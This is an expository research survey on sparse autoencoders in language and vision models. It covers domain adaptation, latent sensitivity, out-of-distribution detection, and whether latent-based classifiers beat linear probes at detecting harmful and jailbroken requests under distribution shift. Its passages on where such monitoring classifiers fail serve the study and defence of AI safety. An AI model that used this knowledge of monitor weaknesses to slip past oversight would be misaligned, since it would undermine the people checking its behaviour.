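If the training text matters most, the obvious remedy is to train on text from the domain of interest. O'Neill and colleagues' medical SAEs reconstruct medical text better than general SAEs do. Their published examples of medical SAE latents include ones for infectious mononucleosis and for the hair cells of the inner ear, while the examples from a Gemma Scope SAE on the same text include latents for the word "often", for "a" and "an", and for forms of "get". Both sets of examples are selected, but they fit the view that a general SAE describes specialised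 text mostly with general-purpose latents.

Specialising an SAE in one domain can make it worse on other text, as the comparison of conversations and general text showed. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this by leaving the original SAE unchanged and training a second, small one on its reconstruction error in the new domain. The second SAE predicts the error $x - \hat{x}$ from the activation $x$ and adds its prediction to the original reconstruction. It has 1,024 latents, about five of which are active per token. Because it has no decoder bias, it adds nothing when none of its latents is active.

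They trained one for each of three domains, using a billion tokens each time, for an SAE of their own on Qwen 2.5 7B and one from Llama Scope on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the share of variance explained before and after:

| Text | Qwen SAE | Llama Scope SAE |
|---|---|---|
| General English web text | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Chemistry | 0.57 → 0.72 | 0.55 → 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.46 → 0.73 | 0.66 → 0.71 |
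| United Nations debates | 0.69 → 0.77 | 0.67 → 0.76 |

Adding the new latents lowered the Qwen model's loss on Russian text, measured with the SAE inserted, from 4.72 to 2.06. It changed the variance explained and the loss on general text by less than 1%.

Without the extra latents, the Qwen SAE, which had trained only on English educational pages, explained 26 points less variance on Russian than on general English, while the gap for Llama Scope was less than 2 points. How badly an SAE fails on a new domain can therefore depend heavily on the SAE. On the debates, both SAEs did about as well as usual at first. Adding a few latents devoted to that kind of text still raised the variance explained by 8 or 9 points, so an improvement of this size doesn't prove that the text was out of distribution.

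Koriagin and colleagues compared their method with alternatives on the debates. Below are the changes in variance explained, in percentage points, with the conversation SAE from Kissane and colleagues added for comparison:

| Remedy | Change on the new domain | Change on general text |
|---|---|---|
| New SAE trained only on conversations | +5.7 | −6.7 |
| Further training of the whole SAE on debates | +15.7 | −20.4 |
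| 1,024 new latents trained on the error | +8.1 | 0.0 |
| 1,024 new latents added to the dictionary, old ones fixed | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| 1,024 latents stitched in from a retrained SAE | +1.0 | 0.0 |

The top row isn't strictly comparable with the rest because it covers conversations instead of debates and uses a different model. Among the others, further training of the whole SAE gave by far the best result on debates but ruined the SAE for general text. The new latents provided about half of that gain with almost no loss on general text. Leaving the old latents unchanged mattered most. Training the new ones on the error was only slightly better than simply adding them to the dictionary, which gave the same result on debates with three more active latents per token.

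Further training worked much better when Kissane and colleagues used 5 million tokens to adapt the Mistral SAE to a chat model. But they changed only the model and kept the same general text, so the SAE had less to forget.

These scores don't show that the new latents match features of the model. A latent trained on the error can reduce it by adding something new or by correcting the strengths of old latents. Koriagin and colleagues found that their latents were less similar to the original ones than the other methods' latents were, which makes correction a less likely explanation.

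Another option is to train an SAE on text that the model itself writes. Kissane and colleagues suggest this might work better than training on LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose conversations come from many different chatbots. In their earlier study, the base and chat SAEs for Mistral both reconstructed ordinary web text better than the model's own answers to about 50 instructions, which suggests there is room for improvement. They didn't test training on the model's own text in either study.

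### When a latent misses new examples of its own topic

A latent can also fail on text that resembles the dictionary's training data. Its *sensitivity* is the share of inputs with the labelled property that activate it. Looking at the examples that activate a latent most strongly can't reveal low sensitivity, because those examples don't include the inputs it missed.

The usual automated scores, which measure how well a description predicts when a latent is active, can also hide its failure to activate on some inputs that fit the description. Suppose 1% of passages mention the heart, and a latent is active on half of those and on nothing else. Its sensitivity is 50%. In a test with 100 passages that activate it and 100 random ones that don't, only about one in 200 of the inactive passages would mention the heart. The description "mentions of the heart" would therefore give the right answer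 nearly every time, with an F1 score above 0.99. Several of the medical latents that O'Neill and colleagues list have F1 scores between 0.9 and 1.0 on a similar test. Those scores are good evidence of what the latents respond to, but much weaker evidence that they respond every time it appears.

A more direct test is to write new passages that resemble a latent's activating examples and count how often the latent is active on them. When a property has a known right answer, researchers can check every case instead, as Chanin and colleagues did with first letters.

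Absorption makes a latent's sensitivity depend on the mix of inputs. Suppose a "starts with S" latent fires on every S word except those that have latents of their own. If those words make up 10% of the S words in ordinary text, the latent's sensitivity there is 90%. In a collection of texts where they make up 60%, its sensitivity is 40%, although neither the latent nor the meaning of its label has changed. Conversely, in a domain full of rare words that never got their own latents, the general latent might be more sensitive than it was in training.

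Poor sensitivity matters most when someone takes an inactive latent as evidence that its concept is absent, as in monitoring. Training a classifier on many latents can partly compensate, though *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports inconsistent results when such features are used in a new domain.

### Using latents to flag unfamiliar inputs

If unfamiliar inputs activate unusual sets of latents, those latents could help detect such inputs. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* on two image classifiers, a vision transformer (ViT) and ResNet-50, both trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's thousand categories.

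They trained TopK SAEs on several layers of each classifier and computed the average latent activations for every category, $\mu_{c,l}$ for category $c$ at layer $l$. For a new image, the classifier predicts a category $\hat{c}$, and the score is the cosine similarity between the image's latent activations $z_l$ and that category's average, averaged over the set of layers $L$:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{l \in L} \cos(z_l, \mu_{\hat{c},l})$$

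A low score means that the image doesn't activate the latents usually active for its supposed category, so the method flags it as unfamiliar.

The researchers compared it with seven existing methods on eight collections of images from outside ImageNet's categories. On the ViT, its average AUC was 92.4 out of 100, against 89.4 for the best alternative. On ResNet-50, the scores were nearly tied, at 89.6 and 89.3. Scores also varied widely between collections. On the ViT, the AUC was 98.6 for handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs, but only 72.6 for images chosen to resemble ImageNet's own categories. For those images, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images would also accept 84% of the unfamiliar ones.

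Some of the benefit comes from using the middle layers as well as the last one, which improved the results on every collection. A nearest-neighbour method improved even more when given the same layers, whether as latents or as raw activations. SAEs add a way to see what changed. Karmacharya and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each latent from the 25 training images that activated it most strongly. The labels of the active latents matched the picture more closely on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. Dorrell saw the same change of role in code.

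The method relies on comparison with a predicted category, which a language model doesn't provide, so adapting it to text would require a substitute. The rise in L0 on unfamiliar text in the Qwen experiment is one possible signal, but an average increase of a dozen latents may be too small to classify individual inputs.

A dictionary that represents new inputs well may also make them harder to detect as new. In the coloured shapes example, suppose the category is shape and the classifier correctly calls a blue square a square. With the eight combined latents and a threshold of 1, a red square has a similarity of 0.71 to the average for squares, and a blue square activates no latents, which amounts to a similarity of 0. With the six separate latents, the similarities are 0.87 for the red square and 0.58 for the blue one. The blue square therefore stands out more from the squares in the training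 data with the combined latents, which can't represent it, than with the separate latents, which represent it perfectly.

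## Whether classifiers built on latents keep working under distribution shift

An SAE that misses some features and has unreliable labels could still be useful for detecting a particular concept. The usual tool is a linear probe, trained on raw activations with labelled examples. The probe can use any direction in activation space, including one that matches the label only by accident. If every harmful request in its training set ends in a full stop and every harmless one in a question mark, it may learn to detect punctuation. A classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents has fewer chances to pick up such cues, so several research groups expected it to work better on new kinds of input. Here, "out of distribution" means unlike the classifier's training data, whether or not the SAE was trained on similar text.

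The expectation rests on three premises:

1. The concept has latents, so that a simple combination of a few of them separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it.
2. Those latents keep their meaning on the new inputs.
3. The selection procedure picks those latents and not ones for accidental cues.

The third premise can fail because SAEs also learn latents for accidental cues. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a single latent that distinguished human-written texts from ChatGPT's in one dataset with an AUC of 0.82. The latent was active mainly on punctuation, and the AI texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space.

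### When a sparse rule transfers

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove a theorem that makes the intuition precise. Suppose each input consists of $n$ variables, and the true rule $f$ and the learned rule $h$ each depend on at most $k$ of them. Let $A$ be the set of variables that either rule uses. Suppose also that $h$ labels all $m$ training examples correctly, where

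$$m \ge C\,\frac{V + k \log n}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $V$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the rules on $k$ variables are. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $h$ is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of test inputs, for every test distribution in which the variables in $A$ have the same joint distribution as in training. The other variables can change in any way. A second version lets the variables in $A$ change somewhat, but requires more training examples.

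The match has to cover the variables that $h$ uses as well as those that $f$ uses. Suppose the true label is $x_1$, and $x_2$ is 0 throughout training. The rule "$x_1$ if $x_2$ is 0, otherwise the opposite of $x_1$" fits the training data perfectly but is always wrong if $x_2$ is 1 throughout testing.

Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the idea with census data. They trained classifiers on Californians to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on Texans. A sparsity penalty controlled how many of the 711 columns each classifier used:

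| Columns used | Accuracy, other Californians | Accuracy, Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Increasing the number of columns from 102 to 702 made no difference in California but lowered the score by more than nine points in Texas. Eight columns were too few in both states. The researchers present this as an association because they couldn't check whether the theorem's condition held.

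Columns such as age and working hours mean the same thing in both states. The theorem takes such variables as given, but an SAE has to learn its own, and the rule we want may not be sparse in them. If there are three shapes and the SAE learns a separate latent for each combination of colour and shape, a rule for "blue" needs three latents instead of one.

The theorem also supports latents less than it seems to, because Aaronson and colleagues prove a version for directions. If both rules depend only on the input's projection onto some subspace, it is enough for the distribution of that projection to match. A linear probe depends on one direction, but a classifier that reads 16 JumpReLU latents depends on up to 16 encoder directions, and the distribution has to match along all of them.

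A classifier that uses few latents may need fewer training examples. The VC dimension of a linear probe on Gemma 2 9B, which has 3,584 dimensions, is 3,585. By the paper's formula, the VC dimension of a linear classifier that picks from 131,072 latents is at most about 126 if it uses one latent, 1,950 if it uses 16, and 15,600 if it uses 128. So at 128 latents, the theorem no longer implies that the classifier needs fewer examples than the probe.

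### Three tests on language models

Three groups compared latents with linear probes under distribution shift, all using Gemma 2 models and Gemma Scope SAEs.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers under distribution shift on eight tasks. They translated the test examples into another language for three tasks and changed the names in the test examples for three more, in some cases replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The last two tasks, on grammar and logical entailment, came with deliberately difficult test sets. The researchers took an SAE with about 131,000 latents, picked the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. On average across the tasks, this classifier did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations.

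In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for detecting harmful requests. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get a model to comply, such as a role-play script. Others came with additions that made the whole prompt harmless, such as a request to count the words in the text. The 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts came from different datasets than the 4,046 training prompts and used different jailbreaks and harmless additions. They also included innocent prompts that models often refuse.

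A linear probe scored an AUC of 1.0 on new prompts from the training distribution and 0.999 out of distribution. No single latent fit even the training set well. A classifier combining about 20 latents did, and it was nearly perfect on new prompts from the same distribution, but it was distinctly worse than the probe out of distribution. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Because the probe scored 0.999 out of distribution, the latents could have done almost no better than the probe on this test.

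*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* covers a more abstract concept, whether the information given is enough to answer a question. The researchers trained their classifiers on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions about them. On other SQuAD examples, the best single latents were right about 80% of the time and a linear probe about 90%. They then tried four other datasets, with mixed results:

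- On equations that might contain an undefined variable, both methods did well.
- On another set of passages with questions, a few latents matched the probe.
- On yes-or-no questions, the latents did badly.
- On questions about people who might or might not be celebrities, the probe did badly and a few latents did well.

The probe's out-of-distribution results also varied a lot depending on which SQuAD examples it was trained on, so neither method was reliable in this test.

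### Which premise fails

Kantamneni and colleagues examined three of the tasks on which latents did poorly to find out why. They first tested the third premise, that selection avoids accidental cues. For each task, they told a language model, o1, how the test data would differ and had it rank the top eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. In two tasks, keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the out-of-distribution AUC by 0.024 and 0.052. The shift had lowered the AUC by much more than that, so accidental cues don't seem to be the main problem.

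The second premise failed more clearly. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the SAE had a latent described as "mentions of living rooms". The latent's AUC was 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on French. When the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. In the theorem's terms, a rule that works in both languages also needs a variable for the French phrase. That variable never changes in the English training data but does in the French test data, so the condition for transfer isn't met.

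Smith and colleagues trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, using either the original activation or the SAE's reconstruction of it. Using the reconstruction lowered the AUC by only 0.002 on new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, but by 0.048 out of distribution, where the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a harmful one rose from about one in a thousand to about one in twenty. The reconstruction error therefore contained information that hardly mattered until the prompts changed. This could be because the SAE lacks some of the relevant latents, or because it reconstructs unfamiliar jailbreaks less accurately in general.

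In the answerability test, useful latents existed but the selection procedure missed them. When the researchers selected latents separately for each dataset, they always found one with an accuracy above 80%. This is unlikely to be luck, since the best of 131,000 useless latents would reach only about 60% on the smallest dataset (484 examples). But most of the latents that worked on the other datasets were not the ones selected on SQuAD. Combining several latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets. The researchers suspect feature splitting, where different latents represent answerability in different contexts. If so, finding the right latent requires labelled examples from the new domain, which could instead be used to train a new linear probe.

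Smith and colleagues suggest that the result on harmful requests may also arise because harmful intent is not a simple function of a few basic concepts. Even a perfect SAE would then have no small set of latents for it. The researchers guess that several causes contributed, and say they are now less sure that a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on new inputs.

The team nevertheless decided, partly because of this result, to deprioritise basic research on SAEs while keeping them as a tool. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simple methods, and they cited similar negative results from other groups. Several of the same researchers released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

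SAEs had helped the researchers clean the data for this experiment. In an early version, only the harmless prompts included questions, and one of the best latents for telling harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. They removed such differences before comparing the methods. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned them too and done worse out of distribution.

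### Results on images

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, report that SAEs improve generalisation in image models. They trained SAEs on the final-layer output of three models (DINOv2, CLIP and ResNet) for ImageNet photographs. They then trained one linear classifier on the latents and another on the original output, and tested both on four collections with the same categories but different kinds of image. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the SAE added or removed:

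| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's own test photos | +0.6 | +2.2 | −1.9 |
| New photos of the same kind | +0.5 | +2.4 | −2.2 |
| Pencil sketches | +1.2 | +0.3 | −3.4 |
| Photos chosen to be difficult | +3.6 | −2.5 | −2.4 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | −8.8 | −1.8 | −4.1 |
| Average of the four new collections | −0.9 | −0.4 | −3.0 |

The SAE helped in five of the twelve comparisons on new collections and hurt in seven, and its average effect was negative for all three models, although Olson and colleagues describe its advantage out of distribution as striking. Some of the gains may have little to do with distribution shift. On new photos of the same kind, DINOv2 and CLIP gained about as much as they did on ImageNet's own test photos, so the latents may just have made the categories easier to learn. Olson and colleagues suggest this explanation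 too, and they note that more tuning might have improved the classifiers on the original output.

The final layer may also be a weak baseline for this kind of test. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) reports that linear probes work better on a vision transformer's middle layers than on its final layer when new images differ a lot from the model's training data.

These classifiers also don't test the original hypothesis, because they use every latent in the SAE. For DINOv2, that is 12,288 latents, eight times the number of dimensions in the model's output. A classifier with that many inputs has many chances to learn accidental cues.

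*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) uses an SAE during fine-tuning instead. It trains CLIP further on ImageNet while a fixed SAE constrains how the model's representations can change. This method had the best average accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet, so the SAE seems to be a reasonable constraint. But it beat WiSE-FT, a much simpler method that averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, by only 0.2 percentage points.

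### New combinations of familiar concepts

Changing the input's language or style changes many things at once. A cleaner test keeps every concept familiar and changes only which ones occur together. The earlier blue squares example did this for reconstruction, and it also shows how a classifier can fail.

Suppose again that the training data has every combination of three colours and three shapes except blue squares, that the directions are perpendicular, and that the task is to detect "blue". The linear probe that separates the classes by the widest margin has a weight of $4/3$ on blue, $-2/3$ on red and on green, zero on every shape, and a bias of $-1/3$. It gives every blue training example a score of 1 and every other example $-1$. A blue square also gets 1, so the probe classifies this unseen combination correctly. The SAE with eight combined latents and a threshold of 1 has no active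 latent on a blue square, so a classifier that reads its "blue circle" and "blue triangle" latents misses it.

Superposition can make the linear probe fail too. In the earlier example, three features have directions $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ that lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Suppose at most two features are present at once, always at strength 1, and the training data includes every such input except the one with features 1 and 3 together. The task is to detect feature 1. The widest-margin probe points halfway between $a_1$ and $a_1 + a_2$. Its output is 0.87 for both and at most 0 for every other training input, so its threshold is 0.43. Its output is 0 for the missing input, $a_1 + a_3$, so it wrongly classifies feature 1 as absent.

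A different probe, along $a_1$ with a threshold of 0.25, would classify every input correctly, including the new one, but the training data gives no reason to prefer it. The widest-margin probe would have been right if the directions had been perpendicular. A solver that knows the three directions and works on each input separately would also have been right.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, ran this kind of test on larger artificial data, holding out some combinations of features during training. Both linear probes and SAEs did badly on the new combinations. To find out why the SAEs failed, the researchers replaced the encoder with a solver. This didn't close the gap when the solver used the SAE's own dictionary, but giving it the true dictionary led to almost perfect recovery at every scale they tested.

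They conclude that the dictionary is the main problem, because many of its directions are substantially wrong. This fits the earlier finding that a better encoder barely reduced the nonlinear error of Gemma Scope SAEs. An older method of dictionary learning, which uses a solver throughout training, found better directions when there were few features but also failed when there were many. The experiments therefore show that a good dictionary would solve the problem, but they don't provide a way to find one at scale.

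Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested solvers on language models, using the probing tasks in *SAEBench*. With a learned dictionary, a solver was the only unsupervised method to beat probes on raw activations for Pythia-70M, and it beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets for Gemma 2 2B. The Pythia result is one of the few recent ones in which a sparse dictionary beats raw activations on text. But the *SAEBench* tasks don't hold out combinations of concepts, so these results aren't evidence that solvers handle new combinations in a real model.

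### Why the results differ

Differences in the strength of the baseline explain much of the disagreement. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that classifiers built on latents were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse than classifiers built on raw activations. For both kinds of classifier, they took the highest value of each latent or raw component anywhere in the prompt. Taking the maximum suits latents much better than raw components, because latents are meant to represent separate things.

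Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same approach on 60 datasets, without a distribution shift. Latents from the last token alone beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Using each latent's highest activation in the prompt raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the baselines included a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the study, the researchers say that results that seemed to favour SAEs repeatedly disappeared when they looked hard for a strong baseline. Gallifant and colleagues, who reported another positive result in 2025 on safety-related text, also compared latents from many tokens with baselines that used only one.

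The type of shift and the particular latent also matter. The "living room" latent failed in French, but Bricken and colleagues found that latents could work well across languages in some settings. Anthropic's later work on circuits includes a latent for the Byzantine Empire that is active on English, French and Spanish text. A description such as "mentions of living rooms" doesn't show whether a latent will work in a new language, so researchers have to test it in that language.

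Classifiers generally did better on language tasks when they used more latents. In ordinary conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues got better results with 128 latents than with 16. But the more latents a classifier uses, the less reason there is to expect it to ignore accidental cues. The hypothesis requires a small set of latents that is also accurate, and no one found such a set that worked reliably on new inputs for harmful intent or answerability.

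The choice of SAE made a smaller difference. Kantamneni and colleagues found that width hardly mattered, that SAEs with a higher L0 gave better classifiers, and that newer designs were at most slightly better than old ones. Training the SAE further on conversations helped with harmful requests, as expected, since training data matters for refusal.

For the SAEs tested so far, the hypothesis looks wrong as a general claim about text. Latents sometimes transfer well, but they are not reliably better than a linear probe and are often worse. The evidence is fairly narrow because all three tests under shift used SAEs from one collection. A different family of models or a much better dictionary might change the result.

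### Finding concepts instead of detecting them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that these tests use SAEs for the wrong job. In probing and steering, the researcher acts on a concept named in advance, but in other tasks the researcher is trying to discover the concept, such as what makes people click on some headlines more than others, or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. They point out that the negative results concern known concepts and the positive results mostly concern unknown ones.

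Simple methods do well when someone can supply labels for the concept. A linear probe trained to predict clicks gives a single direction but doesn't show what that direction consists of. An SAE gives a list of candidate latents, so a researcher can pick out the ones that predict clicks and read their descriptions. Peng, Movva and colleagues don't claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts, and they cite some newer positive results for that use.

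They also explain why latents do worse at detection. A reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a probe on the activation has more information to use. This is a good explanation when the test data resembles the training data. In the test on harmful requests, which involved distribution shift, the lost information evidently included something useful. Losing it could have helped if it had consisted mainly of accidental cues.

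Kantamneni and colleagues found the punctuation cue in the ChatGPT dataset through a latent, but they could also find it with an ordinary probe. When they ran the probe on 2.8 million tokens of general text, it was most active on punctuation. Latents have the advantage that they can separate several cues, whereas a probe combines everything it has learned into one score.

Using SAEs for discovery avoids much of the problem with distribution shift. Once a researcher has used a latent to find a concept, they can state the concept in words and have people or a language model label new data for it. They no longer need the latent, so it doesn't matter if it stops working on French text. A misleading description of the latent is also less harmful, since the hypothesis will probably fail when someone tests it.

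Missing features are a problem for discovery as well, but how serious it is depends on the goal. Suppose five concepts influence an outcome, and each has the same independent chance of having a latent:

| Chance that a concept has a latent | At least one of the five has a latent | All five have latents |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 38% | about 1 in 170,000 |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 90% | more than 99.9% | 59% |

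The first row uses 9% coverage, the upper end of what most types of SAE achieved when Korznikov and colleagues tested them on artificial data (7–9% of the true features). Even a very incomplete dictionary has a reasonable chance of suggesting something new, which may be all that a social scientist looking for one good hypothesis needs. But someone auditing a model for hidden biases wants to know that none were missed, and even 90% coverage would often be too low for that. Real dictionaries also tend to miss rare concepts, which may be the ones that nobody has thought of.

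An incomplete dictionary can also lead researchers to a concept that is close to the right one but not the same. In the refusal experiments, the nearest match in an SAE trained on general text seemed to respond to any mention of harm. If that were the only related latent, a researcher might conclude that the model refuses whenever a prompt mentions harm. This hypothesis could pass a test on new prompts, since mentions of harm probably predict refusal to some extent, and the test wouldn't reveal the better explanation.

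Researchers can check the latents by training a linear probe to predict the same outcome from the raw activations. If the probe does much better than all the latents together, the activations contain something relevant that the SAE has missed or represented badly, so the list of candidates is incomplete or inaccurate. The size of the gap isn't enough to identify what the SAE missed or misrepresented. The gap can be tiny on familiar data and much larger on new data, as in the harmful-request test, so the comparison should include both.
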